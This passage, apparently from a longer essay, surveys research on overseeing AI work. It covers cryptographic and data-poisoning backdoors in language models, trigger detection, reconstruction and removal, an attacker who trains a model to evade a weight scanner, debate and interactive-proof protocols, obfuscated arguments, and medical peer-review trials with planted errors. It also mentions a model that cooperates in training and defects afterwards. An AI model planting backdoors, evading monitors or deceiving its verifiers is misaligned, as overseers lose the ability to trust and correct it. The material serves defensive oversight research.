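Suppose a former employee of the training company sends the bank an application that the bank's rules clearly reject, along with a slightly altered copy. The bank runs the classifier on both, and it rejects the original but approves the copy. The check takes a minute and does not depend on the employee's honesty. The altered application is therefore a witness to the flaw, although no efficient search would have found it. Cryptography depends on evidence of this kind, which is easy to check but infeasible to find without the key.

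If the two applications were borderline, the witness would be weaker. A classifier has to switch from "no" to "yes" somewhere, and the company could argue that the alteration happened to cross that line. The bank would then need other grounds for saying the approval was wrong.

In the construction by Bogdanov and colleagues, anyone can check the disclosed secret by running the network on two inputs. Unlike an ordinary trigger, the secret also identifies the trainer, because nobody else could have produced it efficiently.

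Proving that a backdoor exists does not stop its owner from using it. The signature-based backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues is *non-replicable*, meaning that no number of altered applications helps the bank work out a new one. If the bank blocked every altered application it knew of, the company could still supply others. The white-box backdoors are replicable, so someone who has seen one original application and its altered copy can alter any other application in the same way. This would help the bank investigate, but it would also help any dishonest applicant who got hold of the pair.

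### Recognizing a trigger when someone uses it

An attacker who wants to benefit from a backdoor eventually has to enter a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied whether a defender can recognize it at that moment. They defined a game over a class of functions *F*, each of which answers yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses a function *f* from *F* and a probability distribution over inputs.
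2. Chance draws the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function *f*\* from *F*, which must differ from *f* on *x*\* but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a fresh random input or *f*\* with *x*\*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender has the complete description of the function and can run it on random inputs, but has no specification and no trusted copy of *f*. This is a verdict gap in mathematical form. Someone who already had the correct answer for the input, as with the calendar rule and the year 2100, could compare the function's output with it.

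If the attacker could choose the trigger, or see it before choosing *f*, defence would often be impossible. When two functions differ on only a few inputs, either could be an altered version of the other, and the defender can't tell from the functions alone which is the original. Drawing the trigger at random after the attacker has chosen *f* breaks this symmetry.

The result depends on the *VC dimension* of *F*, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "approve if income is above *t*" have VC dimension 1, because no such rule approves the lower of two incomes and rejects the higher. To backdoor a randomly drawn applicant, the attacker has to move *t* past that applicant's income while changing at most a fraction ε of all decisions. This works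 only for applicants close to the original threshold, and the chance of drawing one is at most 2ε. The most flexible class on *d* inputs contains every possible table of answers and has VC dimension *d*. The attacker can change one entry in such a table, and the new table looks no stranger than the old one.

Christiano and colleagues proved that the best confidence a defender with unlimited computing power can reach is

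max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(*F*) · ε)),

where Θ stands for "up to a constant factor". The defender therefore wins almost always if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(*F*), and can do no better than guess if it is much larger.

To reach this confidence, the defender predicts the suspect function's answer on the given input from its answers on about 1/(5ε) random inputs. A sample this small has about a four-in-five chance of containing no altered answers. The defender repeats the prediction with new samples, takes a majority vote, and rejects the input if the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer. The method works because a backdoored function must be unusual for its class, and more ordinary functions that agree with it elsewhere tend to give a different answer on the trigger.

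In general this method takes exponential time. It becomes fast if the class is efficiently *PAC learnable*, meaning that a fast algorithm can use random labelled examples to find a rule that is probably approximately correct. But the class of all reasonably small logic circuits, which can express any fast program on inputs of a fixed length, has no efficient defence if two cryptographic assumptions hold. The first is that one-way functions exist. The second is that *indistinguishability obfuscation* exists, which is a way of rewriting programs so that if two programs have the same length and behavior, no efficient observer can tell their rewritten versions apart. Under these assumptions, an efficient defender who has the code and the trigger still cannot do noticeably better than a coin toss.

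Some classes allow a much simpler defence than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no checks to the input until it reaches an endpoint. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one in a million uniformly random inputs goes through 30 or more checks. An attacker who wants to change the answer for the trigger and almost no other input needs many checks to single out the trigger. The defender can therefore count the checks applied to a given input and reject the input if there are too many, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

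Christiano and colleagues call defences of this kind *mechanistic* because they use how a function computes its answer. They also give Thomas Read's example of a logical formula that has a single trigger, although every step looks ordinary. At every step, each combination of values occurs on at least one in eight random inputs, so a search for unusual combinations finds nothing unless the defender first rewrites the formula. They left open whether shallow circuits have an efficient defence.

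An experiment on language models supports the idea that triggers can be visible at run time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models with one and eight billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Features of the models' internal activity separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. The researchers knew the trigger when they selected those features, though, so a defender who doesn't know it has a harder task. Separately, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that, for some models, a filter that screens prompts before the model receives them can't catch every harmful prompt if it is substantially weaker than the model.

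The positive results assume a randomly chosen trigger, which is the main obstacle to applying them to sabotage. Someone who sabotages a dose program would choose the trigger to suit a purpose, such as harming a particular patient. Christiano and colleagues raise a similar problem with the worry that motivates their work, that an AI system might cooperate during training and stop when it notices that training is over. The cues for such behavior would arise from the same kind of learning that the defender's method relies on, rather than being drawn at random. But the system's developers have its training records, which the defender in the game lacks and which might reveal the trigger even in an obfuscated program.

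### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may also be able to neutralize a backdoor without knowing whether one exists. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from work on program checking in the 1980s. Suppose a program adds and subtracts two-digit numbers and drops any hundreds, so that 47 + 85 gives 32. The program is wrong on a random 15% of inputs, and 47 + 85 may be one of them. Instead of entering that sum, the user picks a random number, say 30, and has the program compute 47 + 30 = 77, then 85 − 30 = 55, and then 77 + 55 = 32. Each step is effectively a random problem, so all three are right about 61% of the time. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result, which is almost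 certainly correct, without needing to know where the errors are.

Goldwasser and colleagues adapted this to models that predict a number, under the assumption that the true answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. Suppose the right dose of a drug changes steadily with age, weight and kidney function. To get the dose for the 82-year-old, the overseer makes up two other patients whose data lie on a straight line with the real patient's, runs the program on both, and extends the line through the two doses to the 82-year-old. The overseer repeats this with many random pairs and takes the median. Each made-up patient, taken alone, has to look like a uniformly random patient. A backdoor planted for exactly this 82-year-old has no effect, because the program never receives the real patient's data.

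The method can magnify small errors. To guarantee an answer within δ of the ideal one, the basic version needs a program accurate to within δ/(20*n*) on most inputs, where *n* is the number of input variables. With three variables, errors could therefore grow sixtyfold. But the number of runs does not depend on *n*, and the overseer can carry out the procedure without having any correct doses. For a different class that includes shallow decision trees, Goldwasser and colleagues can produce an entire clean model.

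An older defense, which Goldwasser and colleagues analyzed in 2022, averages the model's answers on slightly altered copies of the input. It works only if the attacker has left most of those answers intact. An attacker who knows how much the defender will alter the input can corrupt the model's answers on every input that close to the original. These inputs may still be such a small share of the total that accuracy hardly changes. The 2024 method avoids this problem because it runs the model on inputs from the whole range.

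The correction works only if the model is accurate on most ordinary inputs and the true answers have the assumed mathematical form. The defender can test the model's accuracy with a modest random sample, provided that someone supplies correct answers for it. A real dosing guideline with a sudden reduction for patients with weak kidneys is not linear, and the correction would blur that step. It also wouldn't repair a program whose author left out the reduction, since that error affects a whole group of patients and not just a few rare inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that similar techniques might one day work for real models. Even where the method works, it produces no witness, so the overseer learns nothing about whether to trust the same author again.

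### Rebuilding the trigger rule of a poisoned model

All the undetectable backdoors described above require the attacker to control the weights or the random numbers. Most backdoors that researchers have built into language models instead use *poisoned data*, which means the attacker adds training examples that pair triggers with the unwanted response. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) showed that poisoning cannot give the attacker a lasting cryptographic advantage.

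Many such backdoors respond to a whole family of triggers, for instance all sentences in a certain style. The defender cannot block all of these one by one and needs the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. Kaneko considers attacks in which this rule affects training only by determining which examples are labelled with the unwanted response. If training succeeds, the model gives that response to triggers it has never encountered, so the training procedure has learned the rule from the attacker's labelled examples. A defender with an equally large set of labelled examples from the same source can run the same procedure and get a working copy of the rule. An attacker cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn.

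Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers. One secret rule depended on the number in a single position. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models separated new triggers from other sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. The other rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. Both sides' models stayed at about 50% on this rule, no better than guessing, even though the attacker's models had memorized most of the training examples. The attacker kept the rule secret in both cases, so secrecy alone gave no protection. Half of all sequences counted as triggers, which is far from a realistic backdoor, but three published attacks that rely on sentence structure, style or word statistics gave a similar result.

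The proof does not cover attackers who can influence the model in other ways, such as by editing its weights or choosing its random numbers. It also does not cover ordinary programs written by an AI system, because the system chooses the function directly and does not have to teach a model the rule.

### Where the defender's first triggers come from

Kaneko's defender starts with labelled triggers, which access to the model's weights does not automatically provide. Kaneko says they usually come from testers who try to provoke bad behavior or from investigations after an attack. Testers may find nothing if triggers are rare, and investigations come too late to protect the first victim.

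In another experiment, Kaneko tried to manage without such a source. The trigger rule required an input to contain all *k* secret strings. An existing search method proposed likely triggers, and the backdoored model's responses supplied the labels. The defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels when there were one or two strings, and roughly three times as many when there were three to eight. With ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The learning procedure was the same throughout, so the difficulty came from collecting triggers.

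Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored language models tend to memorize their poisoned training data, and built a scanner that can extract some of it and reconstruct the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, and AI News reports no false alarms on 13 clean ones. AI News adds that the scanner is designed for fixed triggers and that context-dependent triggers could be harder to reconstruct.

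The text a model generates freely does not always reveal the examples it memorized. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and entering that text would not have triggered the backdoor. Search methods that repeatedly adjust an input have also struggled. In a competition Khilar cites, they recovered about 16% of the planted triggers, roughly as many as sampling sentences at random.

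Khilar's own method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the original model and a few clean versions, without running the suspect model. It then looks for words to which the suspect has become unusually sensitive. For the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:" it returned "ledger", out of a vocabulary of 49,152 word pieces. An auditor can then try likely completions and confirm the backdoor within minutes. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, but the models were small, with around 360 million parameters. Resilience Media (2026), summarizing a US government research program on backdoors, reports that weight analysis becomes less effective as models get larger and more complex.

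Khilar also tested the method against an attacker who knows it and trains the model to keep low the measurement that would reveal the backdoor. The method then failed every time, while the backdoor kept working perfectly and ordinary accuracy did not change. The trigger still ranked first in some individual parts of these models, so a defender might recover it by checking a longer list of candidates, though this would also produce more false alarms.

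## What a weaker checker can establish by questioning a stronger author

An overseer who cannot judge a piece of work can often still question its author. If the author is an AI system, the overseer can ask it to justify a step or point to a record, but its answers may be false. *Interactive proofs*, which complexity theorists have studied since the 1980s, make questioning useful even then.

In an interactive proof, a prover and a verifier exchange messages about a fixed claim, and the verifier then accepts or rejects it. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the two standard requirements. *Completeness* means that an honest prover convinces the verifier of a correct claim. *Soundness* means that a cheating prover has only a small chance of convincing the verifier of an incorrect one. A useful protocol needs both, because a verifier could achieve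 completeness alone by accepting every claim, or soundness alone by rejecting every claim.

The coin-toss test from the program checker for networks is an interactive proof, and it is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Interactive proofs can establish far more than short written evidence is thought to. The theorem IP = PSPACE, cited in *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), implies that every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory has an interactive proof, however long the computer takes. This covers "for all" questions, such as whether a fast program is right on every year of at most twenty digits. But the prover may need enormous computing power, the claim must have an exact mathematical form, and the verifier must carry out every step without error.

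### A verifier who makes mistakes

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) replaces the flawless verifier with a person who has limited time and sometimes misreads things. The prover is a language model assumed to have unlimited computing power.

In the running example, a model has written a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organizer lists the requirements, for instance that sessions with the same speaker must not overlap. In each round, the organizer draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15, the comparison exposes the conflict whatever the model replies. The organizer rejects the schedule if any check fails or if the rounds run out.

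Three numbers describe a round:

- *q* is the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. If the list has *J* requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, *q* is 1 − 1/*J*.
- *c* is the lowest probability that the person carries out the check correctly.
- *a* is the lowest probability that an honest model gives an adequate answer, such as the right entries.

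In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the person gets wrong. Its chance of passing a round is then at most

*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The person keeps a score that starts at 1 and multiplies it by 1/*q̄* after each passed check. They accept the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is their tolerated risk of accepting a false claim. For a risk of 5%, the score has to reach 20. Questions that only clarify something leave the score unchanged.

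By the first of the two main theorems, soundness, the probability that the person ever accepts a false claim is at most δ, however the model adapts its answers. When the claim is false, the score behaves like the money of a gambler who stakes everything on each round of a game that is fair at best. Its average never rises above its starting value of 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

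The second theorem is about completeness. If the claim is true and the model is honest, the probability of acceptance is at least

*a*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>1</sub> · *a*<sub>2</sub>*c*<sub>2</sub> · … · *a*<sub>*K*</sub>*c*<sub>*K*</sub>,

where *K* is the number of rounds needed to reach the threshold, provided that the person has time for that many. Neither theorem assumes that the rounds are independent. Each extra round lowers the risk of accepting a false claim, but it also gives a true claim another chance to fail.

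The organizer can ask about entries that look suspicious as well as entries drawn at random. This weakens the guaranteed evidence, because nobody knows how often questions about suspicious entries would expose a conflict. If only a fifth of the questions are random draws, each pass counts for about a fifth as much as it would if all of them were.

### One conflict among 1,000 requirements

Suppose a schedule breaks exactly one of its 1,000 requirements. An organizer who never checks the same requirement twice must check 950 to have a 95% chance of reaching the broken one. (With independent draws, which may repeat, it takes about 3,000.) If the organizer carries out each check correctly 99% of the time, and any mistake on a correct schedule leads to rejection, a correct schedule passes all 950 checks with probability 0.99<sup>950</sup>, or about 0.00007, so the organizer would reject almost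 every correct schedule.

The organizer could look again at each apparent conflict before rejecting the schedule. If mistakes on the first and second look are independent, a correct schedule then passes about 91% of the time. This works because each apparent conflict is quick to recheck, so a false alarm is easy to clear up. But the review still takes 950 checks, so the organizer might as well go through the whole list.

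Suppose the claim is that a matrix *C* is the product of two matrices *A* and *B*. (A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and each entry of the product combines a row of *A* with a column of *B*.) Rusins Freivalds published a randomized check for this in 1977. The verifier picks a random list *t* of zeros and ones, computes *Bt*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares the final list with *Ct*. If *C* is correct, the two always agree.

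For example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the model wrote 51 instead of 50. With *t* = (0, 1), the verifier gets *Bt* = (6, 8) and *A*(*Bt*) = (22, 50), while *Ct* is (22, 51), which exposes the error. The list (1, 1) also exposes it, but (1, 0) and (0, 0) do not.

Each round of the check catches a wrong product at least half the time, for matrices of any size. Suppose *C* has an error in column *k*. Changing the *k*-th number in *t* from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results, so the results can agree for at most one of those values. Five rounds therefore miss an error at most 1 time in 32. If the person carries out each round correctly 99% of the time, a correct product passes all five rounds 95% of the time, and the maximum chance of accepting a wrong product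 rises from 3.1% to 3.3%.

Questioning works well when the task spreads an error across many of the possible tests. One wrong entry in the matrix affects at least half of them, but one conflict in the schedule affects a single requirement in 1,000. Some interactive proofs create this spread themselves by having the prover encode its work as values of a polynomial. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, just as two different straight lines meet in at most one, so checking a random point almost always reveals the difference.

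### When small checks beat one large check

The person could also multiply *A* by *B* directly and compare the result with *C*. This test is exact, but only as reliable as the person doing it. Zhang and colleagues asked when several small checks can certify a claim that one large check with the same total effort cannot.

They modelled the reliability of a check as

*c* = *f*(effort, expertise) · *e*<sup>−load/*r*</sup>,

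where *load* stands for how much material the person has to read and keep in mind, and *r* grows with expertise. Their targets were a risk of at most 5% of accepting a false claim and at most 10% of rejecting a true one. The matrices had 20 rows and 20 columns, and the person had the same arithmetic tool for both methods.

| Method | Bound on accepting a wrong product | Guaranteed chance of accepting a correct product | Meets both targets |
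|---|---|---|---|
| One direct multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Five Freivalds checks | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |
| One direct multiplication, with half the assumed load | 3.4% | 96.6% | Yes |

Four Freivalds checks would leave a 6.5% risk of accepting a wrong product, and six would reject too many correct ones. For a review of *n* equally demanding checks, with γ as the target for rejecting true claims, it is sufficient that each check has a reliability of at least

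max{(1 − δ<sup>1/*n*</sup>)/(1 − *q*), (1 − γ)<sup>1/*n*</sup>/*a*}.

The first term comes from soundness and the second from completeness. For the five checks they are 0.901 and 0.989, so the person has to get each small check right 98.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the single multiplication. Splitting a review therefore helps only if the small checks are so much easier that people get them right more often, even with a fifth of the effort for each.

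Halving the load of the direct multiplication removes the advantage, and Zhang and colleagues assumed all the loads rather than measuring how reliably people carry out either method. Their simulations used language models in both roles. On 198 difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as verifier for the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 and accepted 15% of the wrong first answers and 67% of the right ones without a revision. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones, so its acceptance was no sign of correctness. The verifier also chose its own questions and did not keep a score, so these runs do not test the theorems.

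Measuring *c* for people would be difficult because it has to hold even against a model that supplies accurate records in a form that is easy to misread. An average success rate from a study with helpful models would not establish this. Zhang and colleagues' guarantees also exclude claims about how a program behaves on every input. Testing a dose program on a randomly drawn patient provides useful evidence if any flaw must affect a known share of patients, but a backdoor does not meet that condition.

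### Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

An opponent with the same abilities as the author might find the one bad step that random questions would miss. This is the idea behind Irving and colleagues' debate proposal, in which two AI systems defend opposing answers and a person judges.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about a large code change might go. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The author traces the function on that input, and the critic disputes a single step, a call to a software library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the production system runs a different version. The critic has now found evidence that the judge can check easily, by looking up a version number. This works only if the critic is able to find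 the flaw.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics questions, with human judges. Dishonest debaters at first exploited vague language and avoided direct answers. Rule changes helped against these tactics, such as requiring both sides to state separate claims and then narrow the debate to one of them. A more serious problem remained, which Barnes and Christiano called *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater can often produce a long argument that contains a fatal error without anyone, including the debater, knowing where it is.

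Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for such arguments. To defend an answer, the debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater asserts this claim, argues that it supports the answer, and then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support a false answer. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such arguments were possible for all the physics questions they were studying, and nobody could distinguish them from honest ones.

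Suppose such an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is false. The honest opponent may know from a separate calculation that the conclusion is wrong, but can only guess which step to attack. A randomly chosen step is sound 99.9% of the time, so the judge will almost certainly find nothing wrong with it and have no reason to reject the argument. The opponent can still say that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a correct 1,000-step argument, and the two debates would look almost the same to the judge.

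Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A standard test shows that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*, and divides each range further when challenged. At least one claim is false at every stage, but only an opponent who could factor the number would always know which one. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to succeed, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is hard, so failing to find a factor proves little. The physics arguments had no such obvious warning sign.

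Experts often have good reason to trust an answer they cannot justify in steps a layperson could check. An honest expert may therefore also have to defend a long and unfamiliar argument. Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments and found that some required the judge to be at least 99% confident in individual steps, which they thought was probably unreasonable. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that it would be wrong only if it contained many flaws.

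A 2024 version of debate avoids obfuscation by making the author write out the complete argument in steps a person could judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that for a code change, the author would have to document how and why every piece of the code works and answer every plausible objection in advance.

### Probabilities instead of objections

In *prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose in the same paper, the opponent no longer has to locate the flaw. The prover divides its claim into subclaims, and the opponent, now called the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one subclaim, states whether its probability is too high or too low, and divides it further. In the last round, a person judges the remaining small claim. The prover earns points in proportion to the estimator's errors, but only if it stated their direction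 correctly.

Suppose the prover divides a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This implies that the overall claim is false and that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover divides that subclaim in the same way, the next estimate is off by about 1 point. The prover gains almost nothing because it cannot find an estimate that is badly wrong.

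Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for every prover there is an estimator that keeps a dishonest prover's average winnings low and needs only somewhat more computing than the prover. The extra computing grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so this number has to stay small. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but it constructs one by repeatedly correcting it against the true answers. Nobody would have those answers in practice, so developers would have to find a good estimator through training. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one.

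An honest prover can win if it can answer every subquestion and its argument is *stable*. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with probability at most

ρ · ε,

whatever ε is and however the errors depend on one another.

For example, suppose a claim about a drug is true if most published studies support it, and two thirds of them do. The conclusion would change only if at least a quarter of the supporting studies (a sixth of all studies) were wrong. If a quarter are wrong, chosen at random, each supporting study has a 1/4 chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the claim, one error is enough. Each supporting study then has only a 1 in 50 chance of being the wrong one, so ρ is 50. For a proof with 1,000 steps, all of them essential, ρ is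 1,000.

If the prover can find only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them even when the claim is true, because it cannot distinguish a fragile true argument from an obfuscated false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest treating mathematical subclaims separately and requiring Lean proofs for them. An earlier version of their paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed it.

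Those three researchers and one of the original authors have since published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The prover states which subclaims are true. The opponent can either show that the conclusion depends too heavily on individual subclaims, in which case the prover loses, or pick a subclaim at random for the next round.

Suppose the prover claims that two thirds of the studies support the drug, but no majority does. Then at least a sixth of all studies are falsely listed as supporting it, so a study picked at random from the list is falsely listed with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3), or 1/4. In general, the opponent can choose the probabilities so that it picks a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ in each round. With three rounds and a ρ of 4, the opponent reaches a false claim that a person can judge in at least 1 of 64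 debates on average, and about 190 debates give a 95% chance of catching the lie. If there are 99 studies and each claim at later levels has 99 subclaims, a person checking everything would have to judge 970,299 small claims.

This protocol works for each individual question, not just on average, and following the rules honestly is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. It covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate. Li and colleagues also proved that the work required, which grows as ρ to the power of the number of rounds, is essentially the lowest possible for any protocol that uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. A better protocol would have to use some regularity in how people judge. The newer results make Barnes and Christiano's 2020 conclusion more precise without overturning it. An overseer can check robust arguments by sampling,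 but fragile ones still need something close to a full search.

### Questioning a single system

Debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, one of which argues for the truth. Chen and colleagues point out that this may be unrealistic and look for protocols with a single, untrusted prover.

Classical interactive proofs do not directly solve this problem, because they need a complete mathematical description of the computation. Many tasks also depend on an outside source, such as human judgement or a database, which theorists call an *oracle*. Earlier work had proved that no efficient single-prover protocol can handle all such computations. If the result depends on every answer from the oracle, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore restricted either the computation or the oracle.

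In the first case the computation has to be *robust*, meaning its output stays the same even if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. In one of their protocols, the prover runs the computation, records every question and answer, and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint that commits it to this record. It then proves that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output. The verifier picks about 2/ε entries at random and asks the oracle those questions again. If the output is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be false, and the sample misses all of them with probability at most 0.14. Repeating the protocol lowers this probability further. With an ε of 5%, the verifier needs 40 answers per run, even if the computation used a million.

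In the second case, the oracle's answers must follow a low-degree polynomial. One question is then enough, because two different low-degree polynomials rarely agree at a random point. A standard method converts databases into this form, but the verifier also needs the converted database's answers at points that don't correspond to any entry in the original.

Chen and colleagues expect that redundancy, such as asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer, could make many tasks robust. This would not be enough for their opening example, a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. If five people judge each of 1,000 passages, they give 5,000 answers, but changing three answers about one passage can reverse the result. The computation is therefore robust to only two wrong answers in 5,000, so the formula 2/ε calls for 5,000 questions.

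Guan and colleagues reduced the work of checking robust computations by using the fact that an overseer can often save and restore an AI system's state. The verifier restores the prover to the same state before each question, so that its answer cannot depend on the other questions. A prover could get around this if it had access to storage that the verifier does not reset. In a test, the oracle was an image classifier that judged a handwritten digit from six visible pixels, and the computation took a majority vote over up to 67 million such judgements. The verifier needed only about 76 of them, which shows that the protocol can run with little work. But the task did not need the protocol. Guan and colleagues selected images for which the vote was robust, and they note that the verifier could have estimated the majority by sampling about as many judgements without a prover.

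Digital signatures remove the need for robustness. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026), the oracle signs each answer together with the question, so the prover cannot invent or alter an answer. A laboratory could sign its measurements, and a physician could sign medical judgements. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, the protocol works for every computation of this kind and can keep the underlying data private. The overseer has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to protect the signing key. If the signer is a person, they have to supply every judgement the computation uses, so the protocol saves only the verifier's time. A signature identifies who gave an answer but doesn't guarantee that the answer, such as a physician's recommended dose, is correct.

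In all these single-prover protocols, the verifier knows which computation the prover should carry out. Chen and colleagues state this as a limit of their model, in which the verifier has a description of the task but is too weak to perform it. They leave open whether similar protocols could work for tasks that the overseer does not know how to do. A hospital with a complete dosing guideline could in principle use such a protocol to check that a program applied the guideline to the 82-year-old. An overseer who does not know that weak kidneys call for a lower dose might specify the wrong rule, and a proof that the program followed it would still be valid.

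## Experiments with people checking work at the edge of their skill

Zhang and colleagues had to assume how often a person carries out a check correctly. Experimenters can measure something close to this by giving people work with known errors and counting how many they find.

The count alone does not explain why people miss errors. Suppose a reviewer approves the dose program although its author left out the reduction for weak kidneys. The reviewer may have run out of time before reaching the dosing rules, or tested the program on a dozen patients, none of whom had weak kidneys. Or they may have entered the 82-year-old's data, seen the 400-milligram dose and thought it was correct. Only this last reviewer certainly has a verdict gap. The first did not look and the second did not find a trigger, but if they know the right dose, the 82-year-old's record would immediately convince them that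 the program is wrong. All three sign the same approval, so the explanation has to come from other details of each experiment.

### Planted errors in medical papers

Medical journals ran such experiments well before AI-written work became a concern. Fiona Godlee of the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, and two colleagues took a paper that the journal was about to publish, inserted eight errors and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. They published the trial in 1998, but the journal's editor, Smith, had already reported the main results in *Time to open up the black box of peer review* (1997). The 221 people who responded found a median of two errors. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

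In a later, larger trial, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004, *Effects of training on quality of peer review*) inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomized trials. About 600 *BMJ* reviewers agreed to take part. They were unpaid, had three weeks for each paper and knew that the papers were part of a study. They spent just under two hours on a paper on average, according to the systematic review *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*.

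In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), reviewers checked three papers that each contained nine major errors. They reported an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30% of the total.

A reviewer has nine chances to notice that something is wrong with a paper that has nine major errors, but only one chance if the work has a single serious flaw. If three reviewers each have an independent 30% chance of finding that flaw, all three miss it about a third of the time. The real risk is probably higher, because a flaw that one reviewer overlooks is often hard for the others to find too.

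An overseer needs a correct decision more than a full list of errors, and the reviewers did better at this. Schroter and colleagues thought all three papers should be rejected. Among reviewers who had received no training, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper and 74% the third, so about a quarter recommended something milder for a paper with nine major errors.

The counts may also understate what reviewers noticed. In a letter to Times Higher Education, Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, wrote that she had unknowingly been one of the reviewers in the experiment with eight errors. She said she had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more if the editors wanted them. She was sure many others would have done the same. Smith replied in Times Higher Education that she had no evidence for this and that, as far as he could remember, she was wrong.

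In the later trial, reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did, even though they had no obvious reason to stop after a few fatal flaws. The error reviewers found most often was biased randomization, a fault in how the study under review had assigned participants to groups. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported it, compared with less than 40% of the others. Stopping early may explain some of the unreported errors, but it cannot easily explain why most reviewers who did not reject the paper failed to mention this one.

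It is harder to tell whether those people overlooked the randomization or saw nothing wrong with it, because Schroter and colleagues recorded only what reviewers reported. The effect of training gives a hint. After the first paper, one group attended a one-day workshop on what editors want from reviewers and how to appraise randomized trials, and another group received similar material for self-study. On the second paper, the untrained group found an average of 2.13 major errors, the workshop group 2.96 and the self-study group 3.14. About six months later, the trained groups' advantage was no longer statistically significant.

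Reviewers probably missed errors both because they lacked knowledge and because they weren't thorough enough. If ignorance of trial design had been the main problem, training in it should have helped more than it did. But a day may be too short to teach trial design, and Schroter and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers with long training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly help reviewers detect errors.

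Detection rates also depend on what people expect. Some of Schroter and colleagues' reviewers discovered that the papers came from published articles. A few assumed the work must be good, while others realized someone had corrupted it and searched harder.

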